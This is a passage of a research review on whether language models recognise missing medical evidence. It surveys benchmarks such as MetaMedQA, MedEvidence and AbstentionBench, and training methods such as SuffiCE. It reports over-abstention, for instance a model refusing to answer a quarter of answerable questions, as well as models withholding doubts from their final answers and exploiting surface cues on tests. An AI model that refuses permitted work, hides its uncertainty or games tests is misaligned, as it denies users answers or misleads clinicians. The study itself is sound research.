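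Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, invented an organ, the Glianorex, so that no text in a training corpus could have described it. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from it, 488 in total. The researchers gave the questions, without the textbooks, to GPT-4 Turbo and to models that had not written any of them.

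The models still chose the right option 63.8% of the time on average. Two physicians each answered 100 of the questions and got 27 right, about what guessing would give. They said that the questions relied heavily on invented terms and that they had resorted to guessing. Someone who knew a share x of the answers and guessed the rest would score x + (1 − x)/4 on average, so a score of 63.8% corresponds to knowing about 52% of the answers.

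Since there was nothing to know, the models must have got this information from the questions. Griot and colleagues attribute the scores to superficial cues, test-taking strategies and made-up reasoning. For example, when a language model writes the questions, the right option may match the question's wording more closely than the wrong ones.

The test had no "I don't know" option, so it can't show whether the models would have chosen one. MetaMedQA has that option. It combines ordinary exam questions with questions for which none of the listed medical answers is correct and questions that nobody can answer, including some about the Glianorex. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tested on MetaMedQA often failed to identify questions that they couldn't answer or that lacked necessary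 information.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with two OpenAI models, on 1,373 questions:

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Recognised that no listed answer was correct | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

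GPT-5.5 is much better than GPT-4.1 nano on every measure, but GPT-4.1 nano is a very small model, so the difference is due to size as well as age. GPT-5.5's calibration error is about six percentage points, yet it failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions. The calibration error is an average over all the questions, and most of them are ordinary exam questions, so a doctor who saw only that figure would have no warning about the unanswerable ones.

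The 56.2% also combines questions that can't be answered for different reasons. A question about the Glianorex has no answer because the organ doesn't exist, while a question that lacks a test result might have an answer if someone supplied the result. The velarin question belongs to neither group, since the drug and the condition both exist in the example and the question is complete.

### Patients with a missing detail

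Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, created unanswerable versions of about 1,000 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection for medical training. GPT-4.1 mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one whose absence would most hinder a correct answer, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then tested models on both versions, with and without an extra option to abstain.

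These are results on MedQA when models answered directly, without reasoning step by step. The accuracy figures come from the versions without an abstain option:

| Model | Right, full question | Right, fact removed | Abstained, full question | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 56% | 3% | 4% |
| phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 48% | 13% | 21% |
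| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 43% | 38% | 49% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53% | 45% | 1% | 1% |

Most models hardly abstained more when the most important fact was missing. Qwen2.5 7B abstained often, but it did so on 38% of the intact questions too, which makes it cautious in general rather than good at noticing gaps. (The published tables give GPT models an abstention rate of zero even where they had no abstain option, so those zeros may not all be measurements.)

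The prompt probably contributed. It told models that only one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it, even when abstaining was an option. Guessing also remained worthwhile, because even without the key fact, GPT-4.1 matched the original answer 69% of the time.

To measure uncertainty separately from abstention, Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible options instead of a single answer. They used 30% of the questions to choose a threshold q so that the set would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. In one version of the method, the set consists of every option y that satisfies

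1 − P(y) ≤ q

where P(y) is the probability the model gives to that option. If q is 0.8, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 20%. A model that gives four options 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% therefore has a set of two. Larger sets mean more uncertainty.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that adding an abstain option raises uncertainty far more than removing a fact does. Part of that increase is mechanical, because an extra option allows larger sets. When GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step on MedQA, its average set grew from exactly 5 options to exactly 6, which suggests that its sets included every option. GPT-4.1, the strongest model, showed the opposite pattern when it answered directly. Its average set grew from 1.94 options to 2.05 with the abstain option, but to 2.65 when the fact was missing, so its probabilities apparently reflected the missing fact even though its answers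 did not.

People also checked 49 of the altered questions and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them, for instance by ordering more tests. Qwen models abstained on seven of the 49, five times correctly. Their precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was 71% (5/7). Their recall, the share of appropriate cases in which they abstained, was 13% (5/38). The sample is small, but these models almost certainly abstained too rarely.

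The information missing in this test is a fact about the patient, which a doctor can often obtain the same day by asking or by ordering a medical test. But if nobody has studied whether velarin is safe in pregnancy, examining the patient further would not give the doctor the answer.

### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

MedEvidence, the test that Polzak and colleagues built in 2025, comes closest to the velarin question because its answers depend on what researchers have studied. It contains 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and the model receives the studies behind the review's conclusion, in full where the text is freely available and otherwise as abstracts. The model must choose one of five labels, which correspond roughly to the evidence states of velarin:

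| Evidence on velarin and high blood pressure | Label |
|---|---|
| Twenty trials find more of it with velarin | Higher |
| Large trials find no effect | No difference |
| One small trial, too imprecise to decide | Uncertain effect |
| No trial measured it | Insufficient data |
| Ten trials find harm and ten do not | No label of its own |

The remaining label is "lower". Annotators chose "insufficient data" when the reviewers stated that no study investigated the question or gave enough data to analyse it. They chose "uncertain effect" when the reviewers analysed data but could not reach a conclusion. If studies conflicted, the label depended on the reviewers' overall conclusion.

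For the "insufficient data" questions, annotators supplied studies that compared the right treatments but did not measure the outcome, or that measured the outcome but used a different comparison. This is a realistic test, since a search on velarin would also return many papers that come close to the question without addressing it.

Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse.

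Some answers were marked wrong only because of their formatting, since the grading required an exact match. DeepSeek V3 got one question wrong because it put asterisks around the word "Lower". But even among answers in a valid format, only about 58% were right on average.

Models were best at recognising "higher" and "lower". They did slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and by far the worst on "uncertain effect", which every model handled poorly. The typical mistake among models with at least 40% accuracy was to confuse "uncertain effect" with "no difference". For velarin, this would mean reporting one inconclusive trial of 40 women as if it were a large, reassuring one.

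In one case, a single study had compared daily coronavirus testing of pupils with ten days of isolation. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", and none of the 24 models chose the right label, "uncertain effect". In another, a study of 87 newborns found two cases of a serious bowel disease in one group and none in the other. Only DeepSeek V3 correctly answered "uncertain effect", because the study was small and the disease rare in it.

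The answer key may partly explain such confusion. Annotators used "no difference" both when reviewers reported no difference and when they reported "no significant difference", a practice that Altman and Bland criticised. One review combined two trials on whether draining fluid after surgery prevents lymphocysts, which are pockets of lymph. It found no significant difference, so the correct answer in the key was "no difference". DeepSeek V3 described the trials as contradictory and answered "uncertain effect", which counted as wrong although it may have been the more careful answer.

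Models also had trouble with the "insufficient data" label. One question asked whether at least 12 weeks of computerised cognitive training improves quality of life. None of the three supplied studies had measured quality of life. Only three models chose "insufficient data", including DeepSeek V3, whose answer gave this reason. Polzak and colleagues suspect that the others treated better thinking or movement as a better quality of life, which would mean they mistook indirect evidence for direct evidence.

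The basic prompt listed the five labels but did not define them. A model might therefore have identified a study's weaknesses and still chosen between "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect" by their ordinary meanings, which overlap. A more detailed prompt also left the labels undefined, but included instructions to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence. It helped some of the weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points.

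### When the sources disagree with the review

DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every source, taken alone, supported the review's conclusion, and on 41% when none did. Other models also did better as the share of supporting sources rose. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism, because reviewers sometimes reject what a study claims, while the models tended to repeat it. For example, a study of fatigue in Parkinson's disease reported a significant improvement with the drug methylphenidate and a non-significant one with placebo. The reviewers compared the two groups directly and concluded there was no difference, but all 24 models got the question wrong.

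The gap between 92% and 41% is probably exaggerated, though, because DeepSeek V3's own answers determined which sources counted as agreeing. A source agreed if DeepSeek V3 output the review's label when given only that source. For questions with just one source, agreement was therefore almost the same as DeepSeek V3 answering correctly. This affects the other models' results less.

Polzak and colleagues started with 6,709 Cochrane publications and discarded the most direct cases of missing evidence, reviews that had found no valid studies, because these were "not of interest" for their purpose. About 8% of Cochrane reviews are empty in this way, according to the counts by Yaffe and Jones, so there would have been plenty to include. The test's "insufficient data" questions instead concern single gaps in reviews that did find studies. Polzak and colleagues also left out reviews with more than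 12 included studies and those with sources that lacked a retrievable abstract.

A model that does well on MedEvidence can detect when the supplied papers do not answer a question, but it might still be unable to determine from memory whether any paper does.

### Several papers from one trial

A model must count evidence correctly to report how much exists. One clinical trial can lead to many papers, such as a main report, an analysis of side effects and a longer follow-up. Cochrane reviewers group these papers and count them as one study.

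In October 2026, Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested whether models do the same (*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*). In one example, they gave the model evidence from the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. Only ARISE provides independent support for the claim that erenumab reduces migraines.

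GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts when asked which of the two papers came from an independent trial. In separate conversations, when it had to use the evidence to judge a claim, it wrongly marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent support in all five attempts. The same happened with an asthma drug and a group of kidney drugs. Repeating a question mainly checks whether the answer is stable, so these results amount to three cases rather than fifteen.

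The effect on a model's reported uncertainty could be large. Suppose the only trial of velarin in pregnancy finds harm, and three papers describe it. In subjective logic, with each trial counted as one case, the uncertainty is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. A model that counts each paper as a separate trial gets 2/(3 + 2), or 0.40, even though all three papers describe the same women.

GPT-5.5 largely stopped counting the same trial twice when the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. In two further cases, on HIV and lung cancer, it made this error in four of five attempts without the labels and instruction, and in none with them. It still gave the independent trial appropriate weight. This method requires someone to have identified the trials first.

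Among the smaller models, Qwen3-4B also recognised independent trials in every attempt, but it sometimes double-counted in the same way as GPT-5.5. Gemma and Llama chose the independent trial in only half of the attempts, the score a model would get by always picking the paper in the same position. All the smaller models gave many responses in the wrong format, so some comparisons had no result.

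### Finding gaps that a paper leaves unstated

Salem and colleagues' GAPMAP tested whether models can infer gaps that a text implies, in addition to testing them on explicitly stated gaps. They took 212 paragraphs from biomedical papers, each ending with a statement about what future research should address. They removed that statement and had models infer it from the rest of the paragraph.

With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 succeeded on 84% of the paragraphs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 81% each, and the small Llama 3.1 8B on 31%. Without examples, even GPT-5 mostly produced vague restatements or unsupported speculation, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

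These scores are generous in two ways. A model could list several possible gaps for a paragraph and got full credit if any of them matched the missing statement. A match also required only a 0.4 probability, as estimated by a separate program, that one statement implied the other. Because every paragraph contained a gap, the test can't measure how often a model would claim that something is unknown when the answer is in the text.

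In a pilot with whole papers, GPT-4o listed the gaps it inferred, and 18 of the papers' authors assessed the results. About 83% agreed that the gaps were real, but only 56% fully agreed that they were still open. The difference matters for a model that learns from old papers. A 2015 article may correctly state that nobody has tested a drug in pregnancy, but the statement would no longer be true if a trial tested it in 2020. To report the state of the evidence, a model has to know when its sources were written and whether anything has changed since.

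### Medical conversations

Patients ask a model questions without giving it five labels to choose from. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is based on health conversations, some of which concern how to respond under uncertainty. According to Jiang and colleagues, physicians wrote criteria for judging the responses, covering accuracy, completeness, communication and attention to context. Each criterion has its own number of points, which is negative for harmful content.

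An imaginary list of criteria for the velarin question might award 6 points for stating that no trial has tested velarin in pregnancy, 5 for suggesting safer alternatives and 5 for recommending blood pressure checks, and deduct 8 for calling the drug safe. A response that gives only the two pieces of advice would earn 10 of 16 points, or 63%, without mentioning that evidence is missing. If the physicians had not thought to include the first criterion, the same response would score 100%.

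Later work confirms that a good overall score can hide serious omissions. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ismail and others that tested models on five difficult clinical scenarios, using 184 weighted criteria. Leading models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety, and no model met more than half of the latter.

Other recent tests examine how models revise a judgment. In a Script Concordance Test, the model receives a possible diagnosis and a new piece of information, then rates how much the information supports or weakens the diagnosis on a scale from −2 to +2. Its score depends on how closely its ratings match an expert panel's. McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these items to ten models in 2025. Jiang and colleagues report that the models used the extreme ratings too often and the neutral one too rarely. A neutral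 rating is right when the information has no bearing on the diagnosis, so these models tended to treat irrelevant information as evidence.

Models also settle on an answer too early. In a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, 21 leading models worked through 29 cases in stages. They did best on the final diagnosis and worst at the beginning, when several explanations were still possible and they should have kept considering all of them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that tests of whether models preserve uncertainty are only beginning to appear, and that new methods are still needed to measure this in free-text answers about a patient's records over time.

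Many of these results may already be out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical publications from January 2023 to June 2026. In studies whose models could be identified, the newest model was on average about four months old at publication at the start of that period and eighteen months old at the end. MedEvidence and Machcha and colleagues' test include no models released after spring 2025. The MetaMedQA and same-trial results are for GPT-5.5, which is older than several models in the calibration tests described earlier.

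### What each test accepts as an admission of ignorance

The scores can't be combined into one measure of how well models recognise missing evidence, because the tests reward different responses:

| Test | What is missing | Response that earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exam | Nothing | None; every question has an answer |
| Glianorex | Any knowledge of the organ | None; the model has to pick an answer |
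| MetaMedQA | A correct option, or any possible answer | The option that says so |
| Machcha and colleagues | A key fact about the patient | None on accuracy; abstention has its own measure |
| MedEvidence | The outcome or comparison, in the supplied papers | "Insufficient data" |
| GAPMAP | Knowledge that a paper's authors call for | A statement that matches theirs |
| HealthBench | Depends on the conversation | Whatever the physicians' criteria specify |

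Suppose a model responds, "I know of no trial of velarin in pregnancy, but a related drug raised blood pressure in animals." This would be a good answer to give a doctor, because it distinguishes the lack of direct evidence from the indirect evidence that exists. Most of the tests could not record the whole answer. In MedEvidence, the model would have to reduce it to "insufficient data" and would get no credit for mentioning the animal finding. GAPMAP would accept the first half if a paper had called for such a trial. HealthBench could reward the whole sentence only if physicians had written criteria for both halves.

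The tests also differ in how easily a model can earn credit without recognising that evidence is missing. A model that always answered "insufficient data" would get every MedEvidence question with that answer right and all the others wrong, so its overall accuracy would be low. In GAPMAP's test of implied gaps, a model could list many gaps per paragraph without penalty. Machcha and colleagues' comparison with human judgments is the most informative in this respect because it counts both unnecessary and missing abstentions, though it covers only 49 questions.

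## Can training or retrieval make models report missing evidence?

Most of the models in these medical tests were general-purpose assistants, tested as released. Developers could instead train a model to report missing evidence, or connect it to a search system so it can look for relevant studies. Either change can increase or reduce abstention, depending on how it is done.

### Ordinary post-training

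*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. A response counted as an abstention if it gave no definite answer, so expressing doubt or asking for the missing detail was enough.

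The models did best on questions with no known answer, and they abstained on nearly all of one such set. These questions are the closest to the one about velarin in pregnancy, but they often concern future events or famous mysteries, which a model can recognise from the wording. On a set of medical cases with missing details, the models almost never abstained. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often, so size hardly mattered.

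Kirichenko and colleagues tested how each stage of post-training affects abstention, using Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage. Training on example conversations and on human preferences mostly increased abstention. The exception was that training on example conversations sharply reduced abstention on questions with a missing detail, perhaps because few of the examples included such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention.

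Training for step-by-step reasoning relies heavily on such problems. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate, but it abstained as often as before or less. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model and caused few unnecessary abstentions.

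*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (autumn 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared reasoning models from six families with their non-reasoning versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered, and they reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on Minecraft, a video game whose developers keep adding items that older documents can't describe. It used 300 questions about features whose wiki pages first appeared after March 2025, and 700 about older features. Among 27 models, neither larger nor newer ones were significantly better at admitting that they lacked an answer. Without search, turning on reasoning significantly reduced such admissions in 8 of the 13 models where it could be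 switched on, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly increased them in none. Most of the lost admissions became claims that the item did not exist. Counting those claims as abstentions would change the finding, but a model has no basis for making them.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can also make models abstain more often if developers reward abstention. Ren and colleagues did this when they trained models to recognise their own limits. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

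*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sentence in the prompt to adjust the reward for abstaining, much like the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a reward of 0.6 for abstaining corresponds to a confidence target of 60%.

A doctor would learn more from a model that also named the missing information. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a model for doing this. The model, which has 3 billion parameters, roughly matched larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions.

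### Training confidence to follow the evidence

These rewards don't directly teach a model how its chance of success changes as evidence arrives. Li and colleagues designed a method for this in October 2026, called SuffiCE. It works in three steps:

- The researchers present the same problem with different subsets of its evidence. For a medical case, one version might contain only the patient's history, and another the history and an X-ray.
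- A model answers each version ten times, and a grader compares the answers with the known diagnosis. The share of right answers is the success rate, r.
- A copy of the model sees each version and must choose between A (answer now) and S (seek more information). The researchers train its probability of choosing A to match r.

If a and s are the model's scores for the two letters, the confidence c and the loss that training reduces are

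c = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eˢ)

loss = −r ln c − (1 − r) ln(1 − c)

The average loss is lowest when c equals the true probability of a right answer, even though ten answers give only a rough estimate of that probability.

One case concerns a two-day-old boy with a swollen abdomen who is vomiting bile. An X-ray shows that his bowel is blocked, but only a biopsy can confirm the cause, Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

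| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All of these | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model was nearly certain in every version. After training, it became confident only once it had the biopsy.

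Li and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the confidence is the sum of the error in a problem's average confidence and the error in how confidence changes between versions of that problem. In the boy's case the average success rate is 0.60, so a model that always reported 0.60 would have the right average but an error of 0.112, all because its confidence did not change with the evidence. The untrained model's error is 0.255, of which 0.151 comes from the average and 0.104 from the changes. After training, the total error is 0.022.

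Across four models and three sets of questions, SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60%. The largest reduction was for Qwen3.5-9B on diagnoses from MedQA:

| Confidence | Brier score | AUROC | Correlation with changes in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.268 | 0.746 | 0.367 |
| Rescaled without retraining | 0.134 | 0.746 | 0.514 |
| SuffiCE | 0.107 | 0.815 | 0.630 |

Simple rescaling accounts for most of that reduction, because the untrained model was so overconfident. But rescaling can't change which cases the model is more confident about, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

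SuffiCE also helped with questions that require combining three documents. One example is who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The documents identify the religion as Islam, the convert as Ali and the arbitrator as Abu Musa Ashaari. When given only the first two documents for questions of this type, the untrained model had an average confidence of 0.71 but succeeded only 6% of the time. Training lowered its average confidence to 0.16. Having only the first two documents is similar to having many papers on velarin and many on pregnancy but none on the two together.

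The benefit does not reliably carry over to other data. After training on MedQA, Qwen3.5-9B ranked emergency-room cases better, but its Brier score on them worsened from 0.124 to 0.167.

### The need for known answers

Calculating SuffiCE's success rate requires a grader who knows the right answer. No such grader exists for the velarin question, so nobody can compute a training target for it. A model trained on questions with known answers might still generalise to questions without them, but the weak transfer between two sets of medical cases gives little reason to rely on that.

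SuffiCE also measures whether the model is likely to be right, regardless of why. If someone later learned the true answers about the 1,000 untested drugs in the earlier example, the target for a model that answers "no" would be 0.95 even with no study in the prompt, so the model would learn to answer. SuffiCE's alternative to answering is to seek more information, which makes sense only if there is information to find.

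Methods that guarantee a maximum error rate have the same requirement. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose an uncertainty threshold from a set of answered questions. For each candidate threshold, they take the n answers that would pass it and compute an upper bound on their true error rate. One version is

upper bound = share wrong + √[ln(K/δ) / 2n]

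where K is the number of candidate thresholds and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose there are 20 thresholds, δ is 5%, and 40 of the 1,000 answers that pass one of them are wrong. The bound is 4% plus 5.5%, or 9.5%, so that threshold is acceptable to someone who tolerates 10% errors. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the answered ones statistically. Questions that nobody has studied probably don't, because researchers choose what to study.

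### When retrieved documents lack the answer

With retrieval, it is possible to check whether the documents contain enough information to answer a question without knowing the correct answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of documents sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

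With one worked example in the prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified whether documents were sufficient to answer a question in 93% of 115 difficult cases. It could apply the same test to papers about velarin. However, the test counts documents as insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, so the label doesn't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

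The now-old models in this study abstained less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that decline is desirable, since documents let a model answer more questions correctly. But all the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

In *DeclineCraft*, by contrast, models reported missing knowledge more often after a single search in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides (the answer is 4). The search returned passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, and Gemma 4 31B correctly responded that they did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, gave the unjustified "no" that CROWN-QA tests for, answering that copper horse armor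 was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points.

Part of the gain disappeared when models could request up to two further searches. Admissions fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% with one search and 69.3% with more). Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced admissions. Perhaps the extra text gives models more material for a plausible guess.

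In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let nine models search up to ten times per question. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from about 56% to 69%, while abstention on unanswerable ones fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one 3-billion-parameter model. Average abstention among the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and it did not fall on questions with no known answer.

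The content of the documents seems to matter more than whether a model can search. Six models abstained from answering unanswerable questions 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant documents supported some answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was no answer. Some of this difference may arise because well-known mysteries attract more documents that describe them as unsolved. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results for unanswerable questions. An empty Cochrane review would be such a document, but most untested drugs have no such review.

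GPT-4o mini abstained less often on unanswerable questions after a series of answerable ones. A doctor who asked several routine questions before the one about velarin might therefore be more likely to get a made-up answer.

A system can also assess its memory and its retrieved documents separately. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small predictors to estimate whether an answer from each source would be right, and to abstain if neither would. This suits questions for which neither the corpus nor the search results contain evidence, but the predictors, like SuffiCE, learn from questions with known answers.

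### What an empty search shows

If a search finds no trial of velarin in pregnancy, there may be none, the trial may be missing from the search index, or the query may have failed to find it. In *DeclineCraft*, copper horse armor was real and the wiki described it, but the models searched an older copy. Even when that copy contained the answer, the five retrieved passages included the right one only 91% of the time.

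How much each explanation matters depends on how common such studies are. Suppose the index contains 80% of existing trials, and the query finds 90% of those:

| Explanation for an empty search | If 10% of such drugs have a trial | If 70% have one |
|---|---|---|
| No trial exists | 97% | 60% |
| The trial is not in the index | 2% | 28% |
| The query missed it | 1% | 11% |

Trials rarely include pregnant women, so a search that finds no trial of velarin in pregnancy is good evidence that none exists. If a search found nothing on a common side effect in ordinary patients, that would more often mean something was wrong with the search.

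Systems can at least describe what their search covered. The refusals in *PassiveQA* (2026) show whether a topic is missing from the system's database or is there without the required information. Asked about velarin in pregnancy, such a system could answer either "this database has nothing on velarin" or "this database has papers on velarin but none on pregnancy". Neither answer would establish that no study exists elsewhere.

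People can easily mistake a failed search for a gap in research. Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, took 2,972 questions that physicians and researchers had sent to the company Atropos Health. They ran the questions through search tools and had a language model give each answer a badge:

- Green means that the documents directly answer the question and the answer relies only on them.
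- Yellow means that the documents are related but do not directly answer the question, and the answer still relies only on them.
- Red covers everything else, including answers with invented content.

A yellow badge is close to a report that only indirect evidence was found, but it reflects only one tool's findings. Baldwin and colleagues interpret it as a sign that no study has addressed the question. System, which searches the PubMed database of medical papers, earned green badges on 44.6% of questions. Perplexity, restricted to academic publications, earned them on 21.3% of the 1,739 questions it received.

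Both tools earned green badges on 11.1% of the shared questions and neither did on 45.3%, so System succeeded on about 42% of the questions on which Perplexity failed. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that published sources alone leave about 55% of questions inadequately addressed, but that is the better tool's failure rate, and both tools failed on only 45%. An estimate based on the overlap between the tools, like those made from two searches for papers, would suggest that about 85% of the questions have published evidence, although mistaken badges could distort that figure.

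All five authors work at Atropos Health, which produces new studies from patient records to answer doctors' questions, so they have a commercial interest in a large gap. Atropos's library received the most green badges, 50.1%, on questions from the company's own service.

### Checking a claim condition by condition

A more detailed check can show which part of a claim lacks evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) have a language model split a scientific claim into conditions and mark the critical ones. For the claim that velarin raises blood pressure in pregnancy, the conditions might be that the patients were pregnant, took velarin, and had higher blood pressure than a comparison group.

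A second, smaller model then compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence and estimates how strongly the sentence supports or contradicts it. A condition counts as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it strongly enough. Otherwise, it counts as supported if any sentence supports it strongly enough, and as missing if none does. The system accepts the claim if the evidence supports every critical condition, rejects it if the evidence contradicts any of them, and otherwise reports that it does not have enough information. Given papers about men and non-pregnant women, it could report that evidence on pregnancy is missing.

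Its confidence score loses some of this detail. For each critical condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support, ignores the sign, and uses the largest result:

confidence = max |support − contradiction|

Confidence is 0 if the only critical condition scores 0.95 for both support and contradiction, and also if it scores 0.02 for both because no sentence is relevant. A system that abstains at low confidence would therefore treat conflicting and missing evidence alike.

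Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the method on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. When they switched off the evidence check, the system always reported "not enough information" and was 100% accurate, which implies that every claim in their sample lacked sufficient evidence. The full method was right about 40% of the time with each of six language models, so it wrongly accepted or rejected about 60% of the claims. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can recognise missing evidence, though the researchers do not present it that way, and the method usually failed.

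### Useful answers withheld

Every method that increases abstention risks withholding right answers. Xie and colleagues measured both effects for several changes to the prompt or the documents, averaged over six models:

| Change | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Permission to abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% |
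| Judging first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Added documents indicating that there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% |

Examples of abstention lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points and raised abstention on unanswerable ones by 13.2 points. If 5 in 100 questions were unanswerable, a model would lose about 1.7 correct answers and gain about 0.7 correct abstentions per 100 questions. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the gains outweigh the losses when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. In medicine, an invented answer is often worse than a withheld one, so the change could be worthwhile at a lower share.

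The effect on accuracy also varies between models. Allowing models to abstain lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 5.5 points but slightly raised Qwen3-235B's. Some models are cautious to begin with. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining when it should, but abstained on 25.9% of answerable questions, compared with 12.0% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

Training can have a similar drawback. When Joren and colleagues trained a Mistral model on examples answered "I don't know", it abstained more but gave fewer right answers. SuffiCE reduces this loss by improving the choice of questions to answer. When a model answered only the half of the MedQA questions it was most confident about, it got 74% of them right with SuffiCE and 65% without. If it would have got half of all the questions right, as Qwen3.5-9B did, it would withhold 13 right answers per 100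 questions with SuffiCE instead of 17.

Withholding answers based on a poor confidence score can fail to make the remaining answers more accurate. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts. For every model, withholding the least confident fifth of the answers left the rest slightly less accurate than the full set.

The strictest rule would be to abstain whenever the documents are insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases, so this rule would withhold many correct answers. They got better results by combining the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence, which raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions the model answered. However, some of the correct answers that the strict rule would withhold are worth little because a model can be right by chance. On a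 yes-or-no question such as whether velarin raises blood pressure in pregnancy, random guessing is right half the time.

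## How can confidence be checked on questions no study has answered?

On a single question, a lucky guess looks the same as a well-founded answer, so researchers measure calibration over many questions with known answers. Nobody can score a model's answers about velarin in pregnancy until someone runs a trial. But some questions with no answer today will have one next year, so researchers can record a model's forecasts now and score them when the results arrive.

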